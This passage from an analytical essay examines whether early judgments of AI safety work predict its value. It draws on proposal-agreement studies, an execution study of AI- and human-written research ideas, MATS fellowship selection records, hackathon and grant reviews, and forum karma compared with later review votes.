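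Both figures cover only comparisons that a confident researcher had already found clear. Comparing proposals within each of the 45 questions allows 540 comparisons (three pairs for each of four researchers), but only 19 pairs passed the filters for confidence and score gap. A few proposals also appear in many of the pairs. Without the four that appear most often, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%. A funder deciding which of two middling applications gets the last of the money shouldn't expect agreement close to 77%.

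The 77% is still good news for funders in one respect. The outside researchers did not have to be confident, yet they usually preferred the same proposal. When an experienced safety researcher is sure that one proposal is much better than another, colleagues will probably agree.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. Because a model did the sorting, the percentages are rough. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. In 9%, one of them didn't know about earlier work, and in 5% they differed over how well the proposals answered the question. The schedule allowed only six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so more reading time and clearer writing might have prevented many of these disagreements.

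Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. For example, one researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while a partner thought it was unoriginal, and both kept their rankings after talking. A later outcome could show who was right about whether a technique works, but not how much weight novelty deserves.

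Researchers are not always consistent with their own earlier ratings either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University each rate one idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would be repeated. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). One person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before noise became an unlikely explanation. The correlation may overstate consistency, because each researcher had a different repeated idea, so someone who was generous both times also counted as consistent. Some of the disagreement between two judges therefore comes from variation in each judge's own ratings rather than a difference of opinion, and might change if they scored the ideas again a month later.

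### AI models on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 matched the human preference 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Luck could easily produce one such score among 19 models. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, which suggests some real ability.

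The models had particular trouble when both proposals answered the same question. When Fable 5 was shown the questions, it was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. In its written explanations for those 18, it often based its choice on how well a proposal answered the question, although it was told to judge the proposals on their merits. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on those pairs to 47%.

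The gap between 60% and 77% doesn't show that researchers have better judgment than models. The researchers gave their scores after an hour's discussion, while each model answered alone. The comparison also used only pairs on which a human judge was sure. Before the discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another at close to the chance rate.

In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two model-written proposals out of 40 and entered them in a real selection at the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the people choosing. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them.

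The study didn't follow any project to an outcome, so it can't show whether the researchers' preferences were right. Agreement between researchers is a poor substitute for checking outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to predict which of two ideas had done better on standard tests. Five people judged each of 45 pairs. An individual's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but the majority was right on only 49% of the pairs, though Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult ones. The 75% also overstates how much people agreed, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time.

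### Carrying out the ideas

Si and colleagues took the ideas from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In that study, 49 NLP researchers and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were AI-generated, and rated the AI ideas as more novel. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 66% on the same measure for papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores.

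For the second study, 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned them an idea within those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers had three months, worked an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

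| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

*Scores from Si and colleagues, before and after researchers carried out the ideas.*

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before execution, and lower on all four afterwards. This reversal is uncertain, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea counts once. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference is significant on every criterion.

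Some of that loss was probably due to luck in the earlier scores, because scores that are high by luck tend to fall when someone else scores the same thing. The AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first. The human ideas in the second study had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas in the first. Even if these differences were entirely luck, they would explain less than half of the 1.8-point gap between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

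The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they had only a proposal, many assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely beat simpler ones. Six AI ideas had called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the models' output, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. The planned human study had been a major reason for the high excitement score of at least one of these ideas. Leaving out all six didn't change the main findings, so impractical plans were only a small part of the problem.

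The reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group when judging them on paper. This should worry anyone who scores proposals, because adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have corrected an error they shared. A safety funder could make the same mistake with any kind of proposal that reads well and is hard to carry out.

The study provides much less evidence about how well reviewers ranked individual ideas. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and -0.09 for AI ideas, but with about 20 projects in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 either way. The scores were also noisy. If two reviews of the same idea correlate at 0.2, and each idea had three reviews before execution and four afterwards, even perfect foresight would have produced a correlation of only about 0.46.

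A more recent test, *IdeaReward* (2026), seems to show much better foresight, but its two judges worked from summaries of ideas in finished papers. They ranked these anonymous summaries two or four at a time. After they had settled their differences, their first choice was the paper with the best conference result or citation record in 84.5% of 200 cases. Such summaries describe an idea as it stood at the end of the project, perhaps after the researchers had dropped whatever failed, whereas the reviewers in the first study by Si's team had only an untried plan.

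Si and colleagues' outcome measure is also a second judgment, made within months by reviewers much like the first group. It can show that a method failed, but not whether anyone would use it five years later. All the ideas involved new ways of prompting language models, and only six of the 43 projects were on safety. The ideas were also assigned at random, so the people who carried them out hadn't come up with them. In an ordinary project, the person who had the idea can change the method when early results disappoint, and a funder relies partly on that person's ability to do so.

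### An experiment that would join the two designs

An experiment could combine the safety proposals and repeated scoring of the first study with the random assignment of the second. The organisers might collect 300 proposals from real applicants and remove only those that were dangerous or impossible. Five safety researchers would score each proposal alone and state their confidence, then discuss the proposal and score it again. They would also record what they expected the project to find. The organisers would keep these records secret until the end of the experiment.

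They would then draw about 70 proposals at random and give each the same support, whatever its score. That many projects would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33, and drawing them at random would avoid range restriction. Keeping the scores secret would stop them from influencing the outcomes. Authors could carry out half of the projects themselves, and randomly assigned teams could carry out the rest. This would help show how much a project's success depends on having its author in charge.

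New reviewers would score the results when the projects ended, as in Si and colleagues' study. Three and five years later, other researchers would rate how much each project had mattered, and the organisers would record who had used its methods or findings. The organisers could then check whether confident scores made after discussion predict these outcomes better than quick first impressions do, and whether projects that divided the judges did better or worse than expected from their average scores.

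The main obstacle is money. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project before computing costs. Safety projects on the scale of the Anthropic Fellows Program would cost far more. Each project has two fellows for four months and a computing budget of $15,000 a month, so computing alone could cost $4.2 million for 70 projects.

AI agents could make part of the experiment much cheaper. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that writes the code for each idea in a batch, runs the experiments and returns the test results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tried a small version of the design with models as the judges. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent NLP papers, predicted the results and ranked their own proposals. Other model instances then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and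 completed 412. A model's top-ranked experiment was its most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that it beat picking the experiment the model had written first.

Those experiments ran for at most 45 minutes each, and models also judged their value. Agents are well suited to safety proposals that a short test can settle, but they would help less with proposals that depend on how future AI systems behave, which was one of the things the researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment disagreed about.

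Even the full experiment would reveal little about rare, very large successes, because a random draw of 70 proposals would include, on average, fewer than one from the best 1%. The organisers could improve the odds of including one by drawing more heavily from proposals that at least one judge had scored 5, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the analysis.

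## Records from AI safety fellowships, hackathons and grants

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from programs that score people or projects and later record what became of them. The MATS fellowship has the most detailed record. An analysis of its selection process, dated 10 May 2026, compares several early judgments of its fellows with mentors' ratings and later publications. It names no author, but it draws on applications, ratings and other internal records, so someone at MATS or working with MATS presumably wrote it. Its written summaries sometimes don't match its tables, which are more reliable.

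### Grades for research plans

MATS fellows write a research plan about halfway through the program. According to MATS, ten former fellows graded the plans in winter 2023–24, partly to give feedback and partly to measure how well the program was working. MATS later wrote that some graders were outside contractors. These graders were probably closer in experience to the fellows than to the fellows' mentors. For the three later cohorts in the 2026 analysis, MATS describes the graders only as "reviewers".

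| Cohort | Plan grade and having published | Plan grade and mentor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.08 (-0.15 to 0.30), 76 fellows | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.44), 72 fellows |
| Summer 2025 | -0.03 (-0.23 to 0.17), 100 fellows | 0.11 (-0.09 to 0.30), 98 fellows |
| Winter 2026 | 0.04 (-0.17 to 0.25), 87 fellows | 0.06 (-0.15 to 0.27), 86 fellows |

*Rank correlations (ρ) from MATS. The rough 95% intervals in brackets follow from the number of fellows.*

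Averaged over the three cohorts, the correlation is about 0.02 with publication (interval -0.10 to 0.15) and about 0.13 with mentor ratings (interval 0 to 0.25). The true intervals are probably a little wider, because fellows who worked in a team may have shared a grade.

The correlation with mentor ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06, a drop of about one standard error, so chance is enough to explain it. The three cohorts are consistent with a single weak correlation. MATS describes the correlation as decreasing, and points out that it was weakest under the newest and most ambitious grading rubric.

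The publication figures have a more serious problem: many fellows had little time to publish. The winter 2026 program was due to end on 27 March 2026 (MATS, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and MATS held the closing symposium the next day (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* appeared six weeks later. In that analysis, only 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had a publication, compared with 94% of the fellows who finished an extension after the summer 2024 program. MATS says the winter 2026 fellows had about six months to publish, but only four months had passed since their first day. The summer 2025 fellows had about eight months after their program, and the winter 2024–25 fellows had a little over a year.

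Measuring the outcome as yes or no also lowers the correlation that can be observed. If plan grades had a correlation of 0.33 with how productive fellows later were, their correlation with having published at all would be about 0.21 to 0.26 at these publication rates. That is still above the combined interval's upper limit of 0.15, so the data count against a correlation with productivity as strong as 0.33. Leaving out the winter 2026 cohort raises the upper limit only to 0.17.

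If anything, the records should exaggerate the link, because good grades help some fellows win extensions, which give them more time to write papers. The effect may be small, since MATS says grades only occasionally informed extension decisions in winter 2023–24. Still, a bias in this direction makes a correlation near zero more convincing.

The weak result has several possible explanations. The winter 2023–24 rubric gave 60 of its 100 points for explaining a risk from AI and how the project would reduce it. A fellow can do this well and still fail to finish a paper, or can publish a paper that has little to do with any serious risk. Also, when MATS surveyed that cohort, the most common arrangement was for mentors to shape the research, and some mentors assigned the topic or offered a list. A grader may therefore have given a high mark to the mentor's idea rather than the fellow's.

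Noise in the grades and mentor ratings also lowers the observed correlation between them. If each plan had one grader, two graders' marks would correlate at 0.2, and the mentor ratings had a reliability of 0.5, then an observed correlation of 0.13 would correspond to a true one of about 0.41. Those inputs are guesses, but the graders as a group could have had real insight into what mentors value. The same correction would leave the correlation of 0.02 with publication close to zero.

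MATS concludes that fellows should keep writing the plans as an exercise, but that staff shouldn't use the grades in place of mentors' ratings. This is reasonable advice for running a fellowship, though neither the grades nor the ratings show which research did more for safety.

MATS has another early judgment that may be more reliable. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, fellows gave ten-minute talks, and the audience graded them for MATS on content, motivation and style. Talks got 15 evaluations on average and at least four each. If two listeners' grades correlate at 0.2, the average of 15 grades has a reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.2 for a single grader. The cohort has now had more than two years to publish, so MATS could compare the grades with the fellows' later work. But audience members heard one another's questions and may have known the speakers, so they would have shared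 some errors.

### What a mentor's rating measures

Mentors give each fellow four scores, but a single factor of overall quality accounts for most of the variation in them. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that this factor accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation in four successive cohorts. Those percentages imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

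MATS attributes the consistency of a mentor's four scores for a fellow to a halo effect, but people who are good at one part of research are often good at the others, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The consistency also doesn't show that a second mentor would agree. A generous mentor can also raise all of a fellow's scores, so when MATS pools fellows from dozens of mentors, differences in generosity would weaken the correlation between the ratings and any other measure.

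The ratings are also a poor guide to whether selection has improved. According to MATS, mean ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, even though the program had changed how it chose fellows. The changes may have made no difference, or mentors may compare each fellow with others they have seen recently, which would keep the average at about 7 however good the fellows became.

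### What the applications predicted

MATS also tested whether information from applications could predict the ratings. It used each applicant's coding-test score, education and experience, and for the two later cohorts it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. R², the share of the variation in ratings that these features together account for, was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 in the three cohorts. MATS wrote in its summary that all three values were below 0.25, but two of the values in its table are higher.

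These values overestimate foresight because MATS chose each feature's weight after seeing the ratings. With enough features and few fellows, even random numbers appear predictive. MATS seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others.

| Cohort | Fellows | R² reported | R² expected from random features | R² after a standard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | about 0 |
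| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

*Reported values from MATS. The last two columns assume that the experience counts entered as three separate features.*

On these figures, the applications in the first cohort were no better than random features as predictors. The summer 2025 result is statistically significant by the usual test, but the winter 2026 result isn't.

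Most of the predictive value seems to come from the human reviewers. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests their four scores alone in samples of 86 and 59 fellows and reports R² values of 0.16 and 0.18. Adjusted R² is 0.12 in both samples, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35 with mentor ratings. This is the most encouraging result in the analysis, particularly since the fellows had all passed a demanding selection. However, a program that had to fix the scores' weights in advance would predict somewhat less well, and the scores might have influenced the later ratings of mentors who had seen them while choosing fellows.

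In the same test, one simple use of AI predicted the ratings poorly. A language model read applicants' materials and sorted their skills into three levels, and MATS used the number of skills at each level as predictors. The R² values were 0.05 and 0.06, hardly more than random features would give. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to its newer system, which also grades research skills, engineering and mathematics. There is little evidence on that fuller version. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the combined score predicted who would be selected but not how 87 applicants did on an outside work test. With so few applicants, the interval is again about ±0.2, and their scores covered a narrow range.

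Oddly, reviewers' scores for applications predicted mentors' ratings better than grades for research plans written during the program. The gap could be partly luck, and partly due to there being four reviewer scores but only one grade. It may also arise because applications and mentors' ratings are both about a person, whereas a plan is about a project. NIH reviewers likewise agreed more about investigators than about the significance of their proposals.

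References added little to predictions of how mentors would rate fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from winter 2026. Mentors gave the 32 who had a referee at an AI safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. Once MATS had taken reviewers' scores into account, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction. In the next admissions round, however, this kind of reference was the best predictor, among reference types, of which applicants mentors would pick.

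### Predicting who would publish

MATS reports that its model predicted publications with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. MATS cautions that it calculated these figures on the same fellows it used to build the model, and that the AUCs would be lower for new fellows.

MATS's AUCs could be much lower on new data. The winter 2024–25 model covered 26 fellows, of whom 18 had published. By a rough calculation, five random features would typically give an AUC of about 0.75 in a group like this, close to MATS's 0.76. For winter 2026, with 87 fellows of whom 13 had published, nine random features would give about 0.74, close to MATS's 0.75. All of MATS's confidence intervals exclude 0.5, but random features would typically score above 0.5 when a model is tested on the data it was fitted to.

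In three of the four cohorts, MATS also seems to have included only fellows who left after the main program, because it assigned those who stayed on to a separate extension cohort. The model for summer 2025, for example, covers 21 people. The fellows with the strongest endorsements are therefore mostly missing. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* says that the analysis filled in missing answers on the application forms with averages, but the detailed account says that it dropped fellows with missing answers.

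Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record contributed more than any other feature in the two cohorts that had them. This finding is still plausible, because people who have published before are likely to publish again. A program that wants papers can use these scores, but they give a fellowship for newcomers little help with applicants who have never had the chance to publish.

### The coding test

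The analysis gives most prominence to a test of general programming skill from the company CodeSignal. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted which applicants would get in, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among fellows, its correlations with mentor ratings were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The two results can be reconciled. Applicants with weak coding scores needed more strength in other areas to get in than applicants with excellent scores did. Among those admitted, good coders will therefore tend to be weaker in other ways. This effect is separate from that of the narrower range of scores, and it can make a useful test appear to predict nothing.

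Suppose that across all of a program's applicants, coding scores correlate 0.2 with later performance, and the rest of the application, which is unrelated to coding, correlates 0.5. The program admits the top 12%, giving coding enough weight that coding scores predict admission with an AUC of about 0.74. Among those admitted, the correlation between coding scores and performance will be almost zero.

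The correlations in MATS's results average -0.09 over 198 fellows, with an interval from -0.23 to about 0.05, which fits this picture reasonably well. The results are evidence against a strong correlation in the full applicant pool, but not against a modest one. They show that, among admitted fellows, coding scores don't help predict who will do better. Ceiling effects may contribute, since MATS reports that 40% of the fellows admitted in winter 2023–24 had perfect scores on a CodeSignal test.

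MATS still tests engineers. For the round that starts in January 2027, it tells applicants for empirical research to expect one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, with a coding test that takes three to five hours. To find out how useful such a test is, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores.

### Mentors' forecasts and the extension

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, MATS also asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to, which is close to asking for a forecast. Mentors thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab, and nine could found a research organisation.

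MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had joined the extension and heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Around 75% had published a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS's two figures for the share with a peer-reviewed paper work out to 43% and 57%. One fellow had co-founded an organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. One had joined such a lab in a job unrelated to safety, and three of the 18 were unemployed.

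Mentors had apparently been too optimistic, especially about jobs, even though the extension was supposed to take the more promising fellows. The comparison isn't exact, because mentors were asked what fellows could do rather than what they would do, and because hiring depends on vacancies. It also doesn't show whether mentors could tell which fellows were more likely to succeed, since a mentor might overestimate everyone's chances and still rank them correctly. To check this, MATS would need to match each forecast with what that fellow later did.

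The extension decision is also an early judgment, and here the records look more favorable. From winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, MATS lists 179 fellows whose last cohort was an extension, of whom 75% had published, and 116 who had done only the main program, of whom 59% had published. That difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16.

But extension fellows had at least four more months of support, and many told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum when the main program ended. The extra time could explain the whole difference. The second group also includes fellows who chose not to apply for the extension, as well as those MATS turned down. Comparing fellows just above the cutoff with those just below it would help separate the judges' foresight from the effect of the extra months.

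### Why lists of successes don't help

Most published figures about fellowships are totals. In January 2026 MATS reported more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations, and its current website gives more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. These totals show that other researchers use fellows' work, but not whether the program could tell in advance which fellows would produce it, or what those fellows would have done without the program.

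Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. In 2024, MATS surveyed former fellows from its first four programs, and 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment, either in an organisation or independently. But 54% of the alumni hadn't replied. If only half of the non-respondents were doing such work, the figure for all alumni would be 63%. The 2025 survey had even fewer replies from some cohorts. Only four people whose last cohort was the spring 2024 extension answered, and MATS records all four as working at AI safety organisations. The earlier follow-up of that extension, which reached 18 people, had much less favourable results, though some of those people may have found jobs before the 2025 survey.

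In its account of its 2024 program, PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, quotes a mentor who called one piece of work "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. A percentile is a better measure than a count of papers because it compares the work with similar work. Percentile ratings would be a useful outcome measure if someone outside the program rated every fellow's project, including the disappointing ones.

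### Hackathons

Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons in which judges score research that teams complete over a few days. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans for one that Apart and two partners scheduled for April 2026. The organisers expected more than 100 teams and planned for a panel of more than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations to score each project on novelty, impact, rigor and clarity. The prizes totalled $6,000, and the best teams would also get an invitation to Apart's fellowship or a fast track into another.

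An earlier hackathon, held in January 2026, focused on AI manipulation and drew more than 500 participants, who submitted 70 projects. The organisers invited the top projects to present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues judged the format a success because it had brought out valuable work on neglected topics. The posters aren't evidence that the judges chose well, because the judges' ranking decided who was invited.

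Hackathon judges see at least a rough result, so unlike people who grade research plans, they know the team could get the method to work. But they have little time for each project. To give three scores to each of 100 projects, 40 judges would have to read seven or eight apiece. If their scores agree about as well as those of conference reviewers, the average of three scores would have a reliability of roughly 0.4.

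An organiser can't show that hackathon judges chose well by listing only the winners that became published papers, because the losing projects may have been published just as often. Suppose that seven of 70 projects win, and three of the seven later become papers. If 27 of the 63 losing projects also become papers, winners and losers have the same publication rate, and the judges' scores did not predict publication. If only three of the losing projects do, the winners' rate is nine times as high, but the list of published winners is the same.

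Even a complete count would mix the judges' foresight with the effects of winning, because a fellowship gives a team months of mentoring. The organisers could avoid this problem by looking only at uninvited teams and checking whether those with higher scores did better afterwards.

Hackathons suit such a study because every team submits a write-up, and code where there is any, so losing projects are much better documented than rejected grant applications. A researcher could search for later papers and software by all the teams without their cooperation. One event with 70 projects would give a confidence interval of about ±0.24 around a correlation. Five events of that size would narrow it to about ±0.1, as long as the researcher compared projects only within the same event, because judges and criteria change between events.

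A study of this kind would need to define success carefully, because many teams enter a hackathon to learn or meet collaborators and don't intend to continue the project. If a participant later does good safety research on something else, the event has succeeded, but researchers who only searched for papers based on the original project would count it as a failure.

### Grants

There is one independent review of a safety funder's grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), Nuño Sempere assessed 23 of the fund's grants about two years after it made them. Eleven had met or exceeded expectations, six had fallen short, and Sempere had too little information to assess the other six.

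The success rate depends heavily on those last six. Of the 17 grants Sempere could assess, 65% did at least as well as expected. Including the other six would lower the rate to 48% if they had all failed, or raise it to 74% if they had all succeeded. Projects that leave no public trace have probably failed more often than the rest, but some may have produced private advice or unpublished work. The sample of 17 is also so small that, from chance alone, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%.

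Even if the 65% rate is correct, it is hard to interpret because it measures each grant against what one could have expected of it. A fund that expected too little could meet expectations every time and still waste its money. A fund could also fall short often and still do a great deal of good through one grant. Rare successes are also easy to miss among only 23 grants. If each had a 2% chance of an outstanding result, there would be a 63% chance of seeing none.

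The review also followed only funded applicants, so it can't show that the fund's managers chose better than a random draw from the reasonable applications would have. Some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere or done the project unpaid, and their results would show what the fund missed. Others will have given up, and nobody can know how their projects would have gone.

The fund could learn more from its own scores. Its managers approved many grants with average scores between the threshold and the maximum of +5. If their judgment was good, grants that scored +4 should have done better than those that only just passed. Sempere's sample of 17 grants is much too small to test this, because a correlation from it has a margin of error of about ±0.5. A test with a few hundred grants would be worthwhile, even though it would include only high-scoring applications, and the fund's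 closure in 2026 makes this a good time to run it.

One small group of applicants would allow a comparison between people who were funded and people who were not. MATS reports that 42 fellows from its winter 2023–24 cohort applied to the fund for money to continue their research, and 30 got it. All 42 had been through the same program and had their plans graded, and nearly all had a rating from a mentor. Their later papers and jobs are mostly public. The group is too small to support firm conclusions, and the money itself would have helped the 30 who got it. But the comparison could show whether any of the other 12 went on to do work that the fund would have been glad to support.

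MATS could do the same on a larger scale with its own applicants. According to MATS, roughly 600 applicants reached the final stage for summer 2026, and about 63 of those who got no offer went on a waiting list. In two or three years, a search for papers by all 600 finalists would take little work and could detect a correlation as low as 0.11 between scores and publication. The waiting list would be especially informative because mentors thought these applicants were nearly as good as the ones they chose.

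MATS says it routinely admits people who have applied several times before, so it could study some rejected applicants without having to track them down. Mentors rate these fellows like any others, so MATS could compare their ratings with those of fellows admitted on their first attempt. If the two groups do equally well, either the repeat applicants improved in the meantime or MATS was wrong to reject them. Their earlier application scores might help to show which.

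## Forum votes and prediction markets

Rejected fellows and grant applicants are hard to trace, but unpopular forum posts stay online with their scores. LessWrong also reviews older posts each year, which makes it one of the few places in AI safety where anyone can compare early and later judgments.

### Two votes on the same post

In the forum's first version, each vote added one point to a post's karma. A vote can now add anywhere from 1 to 15 points, according to *What past highly upvoted posts are overrated today*. Members earn stronger votes by collecting karma themselves. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) puts the "strong vote" of most long-term members at 8 or 9 points. Six such votes can raise a new post to about 50 points before most readers have seen it.

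According to LessWrong, its annual review takes about two months, and a post needs two preliminary votes to enter the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Reviewers ask whether the post still affects their thinking, whether its claims have held up and whether later work has refuted it. In the final vote, each member has a fixed number of points, and a strong vote uses disproportionately more of them than a weak one. In the first review, one member used 465 of 500 points on a single vote of -30.

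That first review covered posts from 2018. Pace (2020) reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible members had voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. In the comments on the results, a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and review votes. Excluding one post, which voters had marked down heavily because of its author, raised the correlation to 0.425. The 95% interval for the remaining 74 posts is about 0.22 to 0.60.

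The review vote is noisy too. The median post got votes from 17 people, and Pace trusted the ranking only to within about ten places. But combining 17 votes averages out much of the error. If two members' votes on a post correlate at 0.2, as ICLR reviewers' ratings do, the total has a reliability of about 0.81, and correcting for the noise would raise the correlation only from 0.425 to 0.47.

*2019 Review* (2021), which covers the following year, reports "little correlation" between karma and votes in both reviews but gives no figure. A correlation of about 0.4 evidently counted as little. LessWrong's moderators were pleased, because a review that only reproduced the karma ranking would have been wasted effort. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for a later review, or for alignment posts alone.

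The 20 AI posts from 2018 were too few to settle much, since a correlation of 0.4 among 20 posts would have a 95% confidence interval from about -0.05 to 0.72. There is weak evidence that specialists judge differently. When the moderators counted only the votes of Alignment Forum members, who mostly work on technical AI safety, one technical post moved into the overall top ten. More recent reviews include many more AI posts, so calculating the correlation would now be worthwhile.

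### The EA Forum's comparisons

The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The forum held a similar review of the movement's first ten years of writing. Gertler and Addison (2021) wrote in *Effective Altruism* that the purpose was to find out which writings had "produced actual value". Young (2022) compared the review's top 150 posts with the 371 posts that had the most karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, in *Karma Police*. The two rankings correlated at 0.47.

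That correlation is less reliable than it looks. More than half of the 150 posts weren't among the 371, so Young gave each of those a karma rank of 1,000, and a different placeholder would have produced a different correlation. The comparison also leaves out any post that had high karma but finished below 150th in the review, so it misses cases where karma failed to predict the result.

Another comparison tested karma against estimates of impact instead of a second vote. Nuño Sempere, who also reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, had estimated the value of ten posts that won an EA Forum prize. For the eight posts in the comparison, karma correlated with his estimates at about 0.4, with a p-value of about 0.3. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.4 to 0.9. All eight posts had won prizes and one person had made all the estimates, so the comparison doesn't show whether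 karma is related to impact.

### Why the two votes might agree

The correlation of about 0.4 doesn't show how well early karma predicts lasting value, because the karma in these comparisons included later votes. Young used the forum's karma ranking from about six months after the review, and the LessWrong figures presumably include every vote up to the time of the review. Someone who reread a post for the review and upvoted it then would have added to both sides of the comparison. A proper test would use each post's karma after, say, its first week.

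The same people also have the most influence on both votes. Only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the 2018 review, and since the 2023 review LessWrong has multiplied each review vote by the member's strong-vote power. Members gain that power by writing things other members like, so the weighting probably worsens any blind spot the community has.

High karma also raises a post's review score by bringing it more readers before the review. The score is the total of a post's votes, and in 2018 positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one, so more voters tended to mean a higher score. If 20 voters give post A 3 points each and 10 voters give post B 5 each, A wins by 60 to 50, although its voters rated it lower. Dividing each total by the number of people who voted on the post would show how much of the 0.425 comes from readership.

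Karma also stays visible when people judge posts in retrospect. The EA Forum asked its users to mark the most valuable posts of 2022, and the list they chose from was in karma order, according to *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated*. The order of a list affects how many people vote on each post. For half of the 2018 voting period, LessWrong's ballot listed posts by number of nominations, and 15–30% more people voted on the posts near the top than on the others.

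However, the comparison covers only posts that members nominated, which probably hides part of the connection. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and that 196, or about 4% of all posts, reached the final vote. If karma alone had chosen those finalists, and scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 among them would imply about 0.77 among all posts. The real figure is probably lower, since a post can reach the final vote without high karma. Still, karma is probably much better at separating forgettable posts from the rest than at ranking the finalists.

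### What one early vote can do

Readers may upvote a post partly because others already have. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this effect in *Social influence bias* (2013) with a five-month experiment on a news site where users rate one another's comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. They randomly gave some a single upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared and left the rest alone.

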